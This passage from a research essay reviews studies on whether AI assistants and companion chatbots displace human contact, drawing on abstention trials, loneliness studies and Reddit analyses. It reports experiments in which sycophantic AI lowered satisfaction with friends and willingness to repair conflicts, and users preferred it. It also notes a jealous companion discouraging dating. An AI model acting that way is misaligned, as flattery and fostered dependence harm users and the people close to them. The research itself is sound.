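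The closest model of AI use, in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), is about thinking rather than company. It treats a population that can check AI's output as a public good, because skilled people catch errors and train the next generation. People who let AI do their thinking lose practice. They consider how losing skill will affect them later, but not the loss to everyone else, which is the externality. The paper also describes an arms race in which everyone would prefer less AI use but nobody wants to fall behind.

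The public-good argument applies quite easily to social capital. Ann may expect to need a lift to hospital one day, and see people often enough to be sure of getting one. She has less reason to consider that her ties also help Ben's other friends stay in touch with one another. The arms-race argument applies less well, because an evening with an AI gives Ann no advantage that Ben would have to match.

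### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Researchers have measured something like the gap between 930 and minus 70 for social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), published in the *American Economic Review*, reports experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers saw a problem with how economists commonly model network effects, which is to set the value of not using a product at zero, whatever other people do. On that assumption, someone who stays off TikTok can't lose anything when all their friends join, and Ben couldn't lose anything when Ann takes up an AI.

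The researchers asked students to value TikTok or Instagram in three ways. First, they asked how much money a student would want for deactivating their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Next, they asked how much the student would want if all other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for payment. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to the student to have all the participants' accounts deactivated, including their own. To encourage honest answers, they had a computer draw the offer at random, so students couldn't get a better price by exaggerating.

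| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, others still using the platform | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, other participants also asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone's accounts together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would have paid to have the platform switched off for all participants. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for this. The fall from $55 to $39 is a network effect, because TikTok is worth less to a student when fewer others use it. This partly answers the complaint that such effects were undocumented, at least for social media.

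The first and last figures differ because they measure TikTok against different alternatives. The $55 is the value of having TikTok rather than being without it while others have it. The −$24 is the value of the present situation relative to one in which nobody on campus has it. By Bursztyn and colleagues' formula, the $79 difference is what it costs the average user to be the one left out. The 930 in the club example resembles the $55 because both count escaping a bad situation as a benefit of the product that helped create it.

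A user is in a product market trap if they would be worse off giving up the product on their own but better off if nobody had it. The 85 club members are in this trap, but the 15 who left first are not. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order of events. People who join early usually like the platform for itself, and as it grows, a growing share of newcomers join because staying out has become unpleasant.

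Of the students in the study, those who didn't use the platforms are most like Ben. Among those who weren't on TikTok, 83% would have paid to have others deactivate it, and they offered $65 on average. For Instagram the average was $39, but only 25 non-users took part. These are rare direct measurements of what other people's use of a product costs those who don't use it.

The exact amounts are uncertain for several reasons. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. The mass deactivation never took place, because it depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. The answers are also not fully consistent, since 60% of TikTok users would have paid to switch the app off on campus but only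 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students may want a month without the app but not want it to disappear.

Bursztyn and colleagues also ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the idea of switching off other people's phones. Students valued having maps on everyone's phones, and in the 2026 brief only 5% preferred a world without them. But they also valued maps less when asked about everyone's accounts rather than one, so some general dislike of apps may have affected their answers. The drop was significantly larger for Instagram.

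### Why fear of missing out differs from losing a friend's time

Users who wanted a world without the platform most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. This reason came up in 76% of the answers about Instagram and 40% of those about TikTok. The fear depends on other students being together on the platform, sharing jokes and plans, so that someone who isn't there feels excluded. Joining helps because a new user can see the jokes.

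Ben can't get Ann's company back by using the same app, because they would still be apart, each at home talking to an AI. He might start using one because it is better than an evening alone, as the 85 did, but he would be making do. An AI can therefore become popular among people who liked their old evenings better, even if nobody feels left out.

The losses also differ in how much they depend on imagination. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that students may overestimate how excluded they would feel, and about a third of the users who wanted to be rid of each platform said they wouldn't much mind being the only one to leave it. A student who deactivated the app might find after a week that nothing important had happened. Ben doesn't have to imagine his loss, because he used to have the dinners and now he doesn't.

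The TikTok results show that people can use a product willingly and still be worse off because it exists, but the $24 figure is not evidence about AI. A closer test would be to pay groups of friends to give up AI together for four weeks, and to ask the third question of people like Ben, who may not use it at all: what would it be worth to you if your friends stopped? His answer ought to depend on what they would do with the time. If Ann would spend her Thursdays watching television rather than seeing him, he should offer nothing.

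## Whether AI use reduces contact with other people

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it and looked at what they did instead. This is the most direct way to find out what Ann would do with her evenings if she gave up her AI.

Most earlier research took one of two other approaches. Some researchers gave people a chatbot and watched what changed, which shows how new users react but may reveal little about people who have used one for years. Others surveyed people who had already chosen to use one. If heavy users turn out to see little of their friends, a survey can't easily show whether using the AI caused this or they turned to it because they had few friends to see, which researchers call selection. The difference matters to Ben, because if Ann took up the AI after they had already drifted apart, it isn't the reason he lost his Thursdays.

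### Two weeks without an AI assistant

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, as a comparison, one day. Asking both groups to abstain made participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers also checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

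Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and a fifth had never used AI socially. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether getting practical help from AI reduces contact with other people.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied before the experiment began.

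| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew significantly over the two weeks |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
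| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.18 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile for in-person contact, and a fall of 0.10 moves them to about the 46th percentile for loneliness.

Participants did not work longer or socialise less when AI was taken away. This suggests that AI had not been saving them time that they then spent with other people.

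At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or negative change. In 7.7% of answers, people said they had turned to others for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. If nearly all of the 263 people who finished the two weeks answered, that is about 20 people. Some had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues, as Ann used to. More people (18.8%) said they had sought more interaction in general, and others mentioned having fewer distractions or being more present in conversation. Turning to people instead of AI therefore seems to explain only part of the change. But the 7.7% may be too low, because the researchers didn't ask about this directly and participants could easily forget a short call about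 a recipe.

Loneliness fell most among people whose ChatGPT accounts were oldest, while how many minutes they spent on AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines, so giving it up changes more of their day. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since people chose for themselves whether to join in 2023.

### Doubts about the experiment

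About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. Uneven dropout can create a difference where none exists, for instance if the most contented people in the one-day group left. The researchers reweighted the answers to allow for this and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for traits they had measured.

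The participants also reported their own social lives and knew how long they had gone without AI, so those who had just managed a fortnight without it may have been biased towards remembering that time as sociable. Everyone in the study had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. The study therefore left out people who wouldn't stop for that amount, and it may have favoured people who already wanted a break and were ready to make good use of one.

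Cheating probably had the opposite effect. Among those who finished, 19% of the two-week group broke the rules, compared with 8% of the one-day group. Complete abstention might therefore have produced a larger difference.

Zhao and colleagues also chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and the effects they found were smaller. If giving up AI made no difference to loneliness, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about 3% of the time. Effects that only just pass a significance test often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment.

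A follow-up survey two weeks later is harder to interpret. The two-week group was still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations, although participants were free to use AI again. If AI crowds out contact with other people, the gap should have narrowed as participants went back to it. Perhaps some of the two-week group had got back into the habit of calling family. They also said they were using ChatGPT less than the other group, though the account records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Or they may have been pleased with themselves for lasting two weeks, which would fit with their feeling more competent and autonomous in the same survey.

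The experiment may also understate what would happen if many people used less AI. Each participant gave it up alone, while their friends presumably kept using it. In the TikTok study, it mattered a great deal whether one person stopped or everyone did, and something similar could be true of AI. If Ann gives up her AI but Ben now spends Thursday evenings with his, her free evening does little to bring them together.

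Even with these doubts, random assignment makes this better evidence than any survey of existing users. Practical use of AI probably displaces some contact with other people, but the amount looks small for the average user.

### What flattery does to satisfaction and time with others

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI that affirms its users affects their relationships differently from a neutral one. It reports five preregistered experiments with 3,075 people in total.

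The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some had no assigned AI, while the others had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model. People with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. But they spent just as much time with others. If Ann responded the same way, Ben would still have his Thursdays with her, but she would enjoy them slightly less.

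The drop in satisfaction seems to come from comparing people with the AI. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the difference was 0.13 points, and participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family.

This could affect how much time people spend together later. Ann valued dinner with Ben at 10 and an evening with the AI at 11, so a small change in either value could change her choice. She becomes more likely to choose the AI if it makes dinner seem less rewarding, just as she does if it gets better at conversation. Three weeks may be too short for this effect to show up in how people spend their evenings.

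Another of the experiments suggests why someone might not call a friend after talking to an AI. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic version felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. They also expected that making a chosen confidant understand would take more effort. Both effects were larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. However, Ibrahim and colleagues didn't check whether people went on to talk to the confidant.

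These results are compatible with the two-week experiment, in which contact did change, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of having an assistant at all, while the three-week experiment measured the effect of flattery. If a flattering AI and a neutral one take up the same half-hour, comparing them will show no difference in time spent with friends, even if both reduce it.

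The setting also made flattery unusually risky, because the researchers picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help somebody. Most questions people ask an assistant give it less opportunity to flatter. The researchers used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may flatter less.

Evidence on whether sycophantic AI makes quarrels worse is mixed. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict and to repair it. That would hurt Ben directly if he was owed an apology. Ibrahim and colleagues then tested 1,099 people to see whether such an AI also gives users a worse opinion of the other person. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral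 version did, and were just as able to take that person's perspective.

Both results could be right, because Ann can decide that she has nothing to apologise for without deciding that Ben did anything wrong. The choice of comparison also matters, because an AI that questions the user's conduct may prompt an apology that a neutral one would not. So flattery may well mean that absent people receive fewer apologies, but there is less reason to think that it turns users against them.

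People also tend to choose the sycophantic version. In the last of the five experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that built what users preferred after a few minutes would therefore build the version that leaves them less satisfied with their friends.

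### Relief that lasts an evening

Trials of companion chatbots have mostly measured loneliness rather than contact with other people. They show that talking to a chatbot can reduce loneliness in the short term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, compared people's loneliness before and after a session with an AI companion. The AI reduced it about as well as talking to another person did, and better than watching YouTube videos. A further experiment found similar relief over a week. Feeling heard seemed to matter more than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

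A team led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether the relief builds up over time. The team assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and texting Sam did no more to reduce loneliness than writing in the journal.

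De Freitas and his co-authors measured how people felt before and after a conversation, whereas Li's team used a standard loneliness questionnaire at the beginning and end of the fortnight. Students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but this didn't make them less lonely two weeks later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, compares chatbots to chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else but shouldn't replace better food.

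The trial somewhat favoured the human partners. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that most participants weren't very lonely to begin with. Students are also surrounded by potential friends, and Dunn thinks a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

The human partners could offer further contact. Petrova reports that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end, and a fellow student can also invite you to a study group. Sam couldn't introduce anyone to other people. An hour with a chatbot may therefore replace more than an hour of human contact, because time with a person sometimes leads to more time together. The students paired with each other also gave company as well as receiving it. They showed their partners more empathy than students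 showed Sam, and UBC suggests that being able to care for someone may itself reduce loneliness.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked more directly at relationships in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their interactions with family and friends more, but the measure counted helpful and harmful effects together.

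This is only partly reassuring. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. It would probably miss an effect as small as those in the two-week ChatGPT experiment. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot also leaves plenty of time for friends. In a follow-up four weeks later, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, which gives more reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive.

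An earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI was larger but did not settle whether AI use reduces contact with other people. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) describes how 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much longer than five minutes to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more, and nobody was assigned to go without AI. Cathy Fang, the trial's lead author, said that later research should examine which caused which and would benefit from a group that used no AI.

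### A year of companion use

Studies that follow people for a year can detect slower changes, but researchers can't assign anyone to spend the year with an AI companion. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 of them answered all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

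People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told the news site 404 Media that both effects were small and of similar size. He advised against calling this a spiral because something else in people's lives might be causing both changes. Chatbot use predicted more isolation when the researchers measured isolation with a single question, but it didn't predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Low connection still predicted more chatbot use, so the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

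Neither measure shows how much time people spent with others. *Living with AI Companions*, which comes closer, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity. The pattern was similar for people who used chatbots more for companionship or told them more about themselves.

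The researchers interpret this as displacement, but they asked about in-person time only at the follow-up, in the same survey that recorded current chatbot use. They can't tell whether people saw less of their friends after they began using chatbots more, or had always spent more time alone. They measured in-person time with a single question that had six bands, from under ten minutes a day to over three hours. Many participants also dropped out, mainly because nearly 60% of the original sample had left the recruitment platform, and the statistical corrections can't account for everything the researchers don't know about them.

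The study gives better evidence about how chatbot use changes over time. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, even after controlling for their earlier companionship use. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. Someone can therefore take up an AI for entertainment or help and later come to use it as a companion, so the practical and social routes may merge.

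*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provides evidence of selection. In its survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. People who used them this way reported lower well-being, especially if they used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. Yet more intensive use in general went with higher well-being, so how long people use chatbots matters less than what they want from them. Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that companionship use made up for having few friends, and found none. They surveyed people only once. They also recruited them in much the same way as the year-long study did, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence.

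Replika users' posts on Reddit show a similar mixture. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the users wrote increasingly about their relationships, but also showed more signs of loneliness and depression than comparison groups. In interviews, users of AI companions often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or a break-up. A recent widower who talks to Replika is likely to seem lonely whether or not it helps him.

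### When AI leads to a conversation

AI can also increase contact between people. Dunn and two colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to go ahead with the real conversation, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Dunn thinks working out how to begin helped most. The chatbot's supportive manner didn't seem to spoil the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal.

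In this case, AI use adds to contact between people rather than displacing it, and the other person may gain too. If Ann is hurt that Ben forgot her birthday, she could use an AI to work out how to tell him. She could also complain to it until she no longer felt any need to ring him, which is the danger that Ibrahim and colleagues identified. Half an hour with the assistant could lead to a call or replace one, so we can't measure how much contact others lose by counting the minutes people spend with AI. But the experiment concerned one conversation that people already believed they ought to have, so it doesn't show that regular users see more of their friends.

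AI company that fills time a person would have spent alone doesn't take time away from other people. Many companion users may be in this position, since people with few friends are more likely to seek companionship from AI. For them, the worry is about contacts they might otherwise have made, which are much harder to measure than Ben's missing Thursdays.

### Why the evidence is stronger for practical use

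Surprisingly, the best evidence of displacement concerns people who mostly use AI for work and information, not companion users. This may be partly because they have more contact to lose. Ann, for example, used to ring her mother for recipes, so she had calls to give up. Another reason is that researchers have studied the two groups differently. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from established users at random, whereas most companion trials gave people a companion to use for a few minutes a day. It would be a fairer comparison to have regular Character.AI users stop for two weeks and to record whom they met.

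The difference between new and established users could also explain why Guingrich and Graziano found no overall change. It may take months for somebody to stop thinking of a colleague as the person to ask. The larger effect among people with older ChatGPT accounts fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Someone who gives up AI for a fortnight has gaps in the day and a reason to tell people about it, so they might have more contact with others even if starting to use AI hadn't reduced it.

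Short trials tend to make AI companions look better than longer trials do, because an AI can relieve loneliness after every conversation without reducing it over a fortnight. However, the longest studies are also the most exposed to selection. Their results could mean that companions slowly drew people away from their friends, or that people who were losing their friends slowly came to rely on companions. Folk and Dunn found some evidence of both.

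For now, it is reasonable to believe that practical use of AI slightly reduces the average user's contact with other people, and that flattery makes this contact less satisfying but so far no rarer. It is plausible, but not established, that heavy use of AI companions also displaces contact. The effect could still be large for a minority, such as people who already spend most of their evenings with a chatbot.

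### When the user loses company too

If using AI makes Ann lonelier and she doesn't realise it, part of the harm is an internality, meaning a harm to herself that she doesn't take into account. This matters even to people who think an assistant should be loyal only to her, because an assistant that leaves her lonelier than she expected isn't serving her well. It also supports the view that looking after Ann properly will protect other people.

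But it isn't clear that users are worse off overall. In the two-week experiment, people who gave up AI became less lonely, but their emotional state and broader well-being didn't change significantly. Zhao and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier studies of similar length, including work by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). Users may also value things that a loneliness questionnaire doesn't measure, such as finishing a report early or getting a recipe in seconds. If Ann knows she is giving up some company for that convenience and thinks it is worth it, her loss isn't an internality, because she has taken it into account.

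There is a little evidence that people overlook the cost. The two-week group said they used AI less after the break, which might mean they had learned something from it, but their account records don't confirm the drop in use. People can also make the opposite mistake. De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimate how much an AI companion will relieve their loneliness, so some who avoid chatbots may be missing out on comfort.

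Some losses to other people involve no loss to the user. Daniel, for example, is happier when he doesn't ring his father.

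## What other people and communities lose or gain

Daniel's father would notice a missed Sunday call, but researchers who study AI use have mostly questioned users like Daniel. Users' answers still give some evidence about other people, because any contact they have also involves someone else. When people in the 14-day experiment gave up AI, they met others slightly more often. The people they met may have been glad of the company, or may have cancelled on other friends to be there.

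### Partners and relatives, as users describe them

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One of them, a 23-year-old woman, said that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim of that", but didn't think it was a big problem. Chen and Hiniker spoke only to users, so we don't know whether he would agree.

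A 21-year-old woman gave a more mixed account. While studying for her exams, she texted her companion every night until she fell asleep, and she stopped joining calls with her friends. Her relationship with the companion ended within three months. She then started college more confident, which she credits partly to the AI's pep talks, and made many good friends whom she might otherwise have been too shy to approach. If she is right about the cause, the companion took some of her time away from her old friends but also helped her befriend new people. A researcher who counted only her friendships would probably record a gain and miss the lost calls.

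Other people can also lose something even when the user spends as much time with them as before. One woman said that after months of constant validation from her AI, she found it hard to comfort anyone who was having a bad time. She had also become more patient when people lashed out at her, so her friends may have gained something too. One man had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic. Another said that comparing people with his AI made their faults easier to see. Both men may judge future partners against their AIs.

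Many people may be in the boyfriend's position. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

Posts on Reddit suggest that AI companions rarely replace other people outright. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a community for people with AI partners, which had more than 27,000 members, and used a language model to sort the posts by what the writers reported.

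| What the writer reported | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| Using an AI companion with a human partner's knowledge | 4.1% |
| Better human relationships | 3.1% |
| Damage to relationships with family or friends | 2.1% |
| Worse human relationships overall | 2.0% |
| Replacing human relationships with AI | 1.1% |
| Hiding the AI from a human partner | 0.7% |

These figures are low partly because most posts were about something else. Someone sharing a portrait of herself with her AI has no reason to mention that she calls her sister less often. Only 9.1% of posts discussed the overall effect on human relationships. Of those, about a third described an improvement, just over a fifth described damage, and the rest were neutral or mixed. The community also welcomes happy stories, and a second language model's classifications of the posts matched the first's only moderately. The study therefore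 shows that both outcomes occur, but it is weak evidence of how common either is.

Some of the damage came from how relatives reacted to the AI. One user wrote that the people closest to them were distraught at the news and "looked at me like I had lost my mind". A family could feel that distress even if they saw the user as much as before. Partners' reactions varied. One user said their husband welcomed the AI relationship because he could see the user changing. Another user was torn between the AI and a boyfriend who had said he was no longer comfortable with it.

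In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest ways a product's design could add to such losses. Some companions act jealous. One user's Replika repeatedly said it preferred the user not to date anyone else. Less obviously, an AI that can't keep track of several people works best for someone who is alone. A couple who could watch television together may end up in separate rooms if each has a private companion. Knox and colleagues offer these as hypotheses for others to test.

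### Friends and carers who get some relief

Ben might be pleased that Ann now complains about her manager to an AI. Several users said they had turned to AI partly to spare other people. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that talking to her AI companion got her socialising done for the day without her feeling she had "bothered anybody". Another kept her depression from her friends, because she thought they preferred her cheerful, and told Claude about it instead. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that 14 of 15 Replika users named needs that an AI could meet more consistently than people could. Lassman (2026), in *AI will affect your social life, even if you've never used it*, calls AI "a kind of social sealant" that fills the gaps in young people's relationships.

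A friend who has already heard about the same break-up four times may well be better off not hearing about it again. But people tend to overestimate how much trouble they cause by asking for help. In a series of experiments, Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley (*Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, 2022) found that people who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to give it and how good the helpers would feel afterwards. So someone may think they are sparing a friend who would have liked to be asked. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, who seemed to suspect something similar, avoided telling friends and family about her problems in case she bored them, "even though I probably should".

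The case for relief is stronger when someone provides care every day. One young man said that when he has an autistic meltdown, his family tell him to use Kindroid, a companion app. He goes to his room and comes back calm about 20 minutes later. His family get a short rest and probably a better evening, and he says he feels better too. A woman who looks after a husband with dementia might value a break like that even more.

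However, a carer's rest can leave the person who needs care worse off. In Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, Professor Sparrow warns that digital companions for older people could become "a cheap substitute for genuine human connection and care". If Daniel gave his father a companion, his father might be less lonely on Sundays, but Daniel might also find it easier to stop ringing. His father might lose out if Daniel stopped because of the companion, though he would gain if Daniel was going to stop anyway.

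### Users who return to people, and users who had nobody to leave

People can also use AI to practise socialising. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes chatbots as "training wheels" for social contact and cites a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a specialised chatbot. If such practice makes someone a better listener, the people they talk to also benefit.

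Some users describe similar gains without any training programme. One member of the Reddit community, who has borderline personality disorder, finds talking to people exhausting because they constantly fear hidden insults. Talking to an AI gives them energy, and they use some of it to talk more to human friends. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees started using an AI companion after a break-up, saw more of her friends as she recovered, and deleted the app about two months later. The AI may have helped her return to her friends sooner, or she might have recovered just as quickly without it.

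*Against frictionless AI* gives a reason to expect the opposite. It treats loneliness as a signal, like hunger, that moves people to act, for example by writing to a friend they haven't seen for months or accepting an invitation they would usually decline. If an AI eases Ann's loneliness at nine o'clock, she may never send Ben the message she would have sent at ten. But the same relief could make someone who is too anxious to write to anybody more likely to send a message. The effect on friends therefore depends on what the user would have done while feeling lonely.

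Many AI companion users had little human contact to give up. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had no family or friends near her university when she started. *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, found people defending AI companionship with accounts of lifelong exclusion, isolation after migrating, and relationships they felt unable to leave safely. These accounts could not be verified. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who turn to AI when their parents are unavailable or their friends don't know how to respond.

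Even when AI fills an empty hour, strangers may lose a friend they would otherwise have made. If two lonely people on the same corridor each talk to an AI every evening, neither withdraws from anyone, but they may never meet and swap numbers. Some students in the UBC trial did both.

### Whether loneliness passes between friends

If an AI makes Ann more or less lonely, the change might affect people she knows. *Alone in the Crowd* (Cacioppo, Fowler and Christakis, 2009) examined whether loneliness spreads between people, using data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study in Massachusetts whose participants had named friends and relatives, many of whom were also taking part. People were 52% more likely to be lonely if someone they were directly connected to was lonely, 25% more likely if a friend of a friend was, and 15% more likely if the lonely person was one connection further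 away. When a friend who lived within a mile was lonely for one extra day a week, the person who had named them was lonely for about 0.29 extra days.

Taken at face value, this means that if an AI made Ann lonely on ten more days a year, Ben would be lonely on about three more. It also means that if the AI made her less lonely, he would gain something even as he lost his Thursdays with her. If losing those Thursdays made Ben lonelier, some of that loneliness could spread to his sister, even if she had never met Ann.

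But these numbers may not measure influence. Lonely people may befriend one another, or a factory closure may make two friends lonely at the same time. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) showed that researchers generally can't separate influence from similarity in such data if unmeasured traits affect both whom people befriend and how they fare. Following people over time doesn't remove the problem. *Detecting Implausible Social Network Effects in Acne, Height, and Headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) used similar methods and found that even height seemed to spread between friends.

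University roommates assigned more or less at random provide a fairer test, because they didn't choose each other. *Social Contagion of Mental Health* (Eisenberg, Golberstein and colleagues, 2013) studied more than 1,600 first-year students and found no significant contagion of mental health overall, and at most small effects on particular measures, such as anxiety. Old friends may affect each other more than new roommates do, but the result is still a reason to think that 0.29 is too high. Ben probably loses more from losing the evening itself than from any loneliness he catches from Ann.

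Habits might spread as well as moods. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits people form with language models reach others through social networks. Knox and colleagues worry that as more of a person's relationships are with AI, other people, including friends of friends, will influence them less. They think this could weaken pressure to change bad norms and make people less aware of others' suffering. For example, if Ann talks to an AI instead of having dinner with Ben, she may not hear that his neighbour is ill. Both arguments are still conjectures about what might happen if AI company became common.

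### What television and broadband did to clubs

Earlier technologies also gave people reasons to stay at home, and economists have measured the effect on local groups. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) studied more than 600 villages in Java, Indonesia. Mountains block television signals to some villages but not others, which has little to do with how sociable the villagers are. For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, the village had about 7% fewer social groups, and the typical adult attended about 11% fewer group meetings. People also reported less trust in one another.

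Villagers went out less where reception was better, but Olken found no accompanying decline in village government, which social capital is supposed to support. Discussion at village meetings was no worse, and corruption in road projects was no higher.

Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, studied the effects of faster internet in Britain. Broadband there long ran over copper telephone lines, and homes further from the local exchange had slower connections. Engineers had designed the telephone network in the 1930s, before the internet existed. The researchers combined homes' distances from the exchange with surveys that followed people between 2005 and 2017. Being 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange, and so having faster internet, reduced involvement in political parties by 19% and volunteering by about 10%. It had no significant effect on contact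 with friends and family.

Both studies support one part of the worry about AI, that people can gladly take up something at home and leave their local groups weaker. They also capture the effect of members' departures on one another, which experiments on individuals miss. A television signal reaches a whole village, so Olken's estimate includes any members who left because others had left, as the 85 did in the club of a hundred people.

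Applying the percentages to AI would be a mistake. Fourteen minutes a day is close to the minimum that Zhao and colleagues required of their ChatGPT users, but much of that use was for work, whereas villagers presumably watched television when they might have been at a meeting. People can also watch television together, and it brings new ideas into a village, which could affect trust even if nobody stayed at home.

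AI may also compete with different kinds of contact than broadband did. Broadband drew people away from parties and voluntary work but did not affect close relationships. An AI companion offers private conversation, so it may compete more with close relationships than with groups such as a bowling club. A general-purpose assistant could even help a club by doing its accounts, if the club would otherwise close because nobody wanted to be treasurer.

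### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

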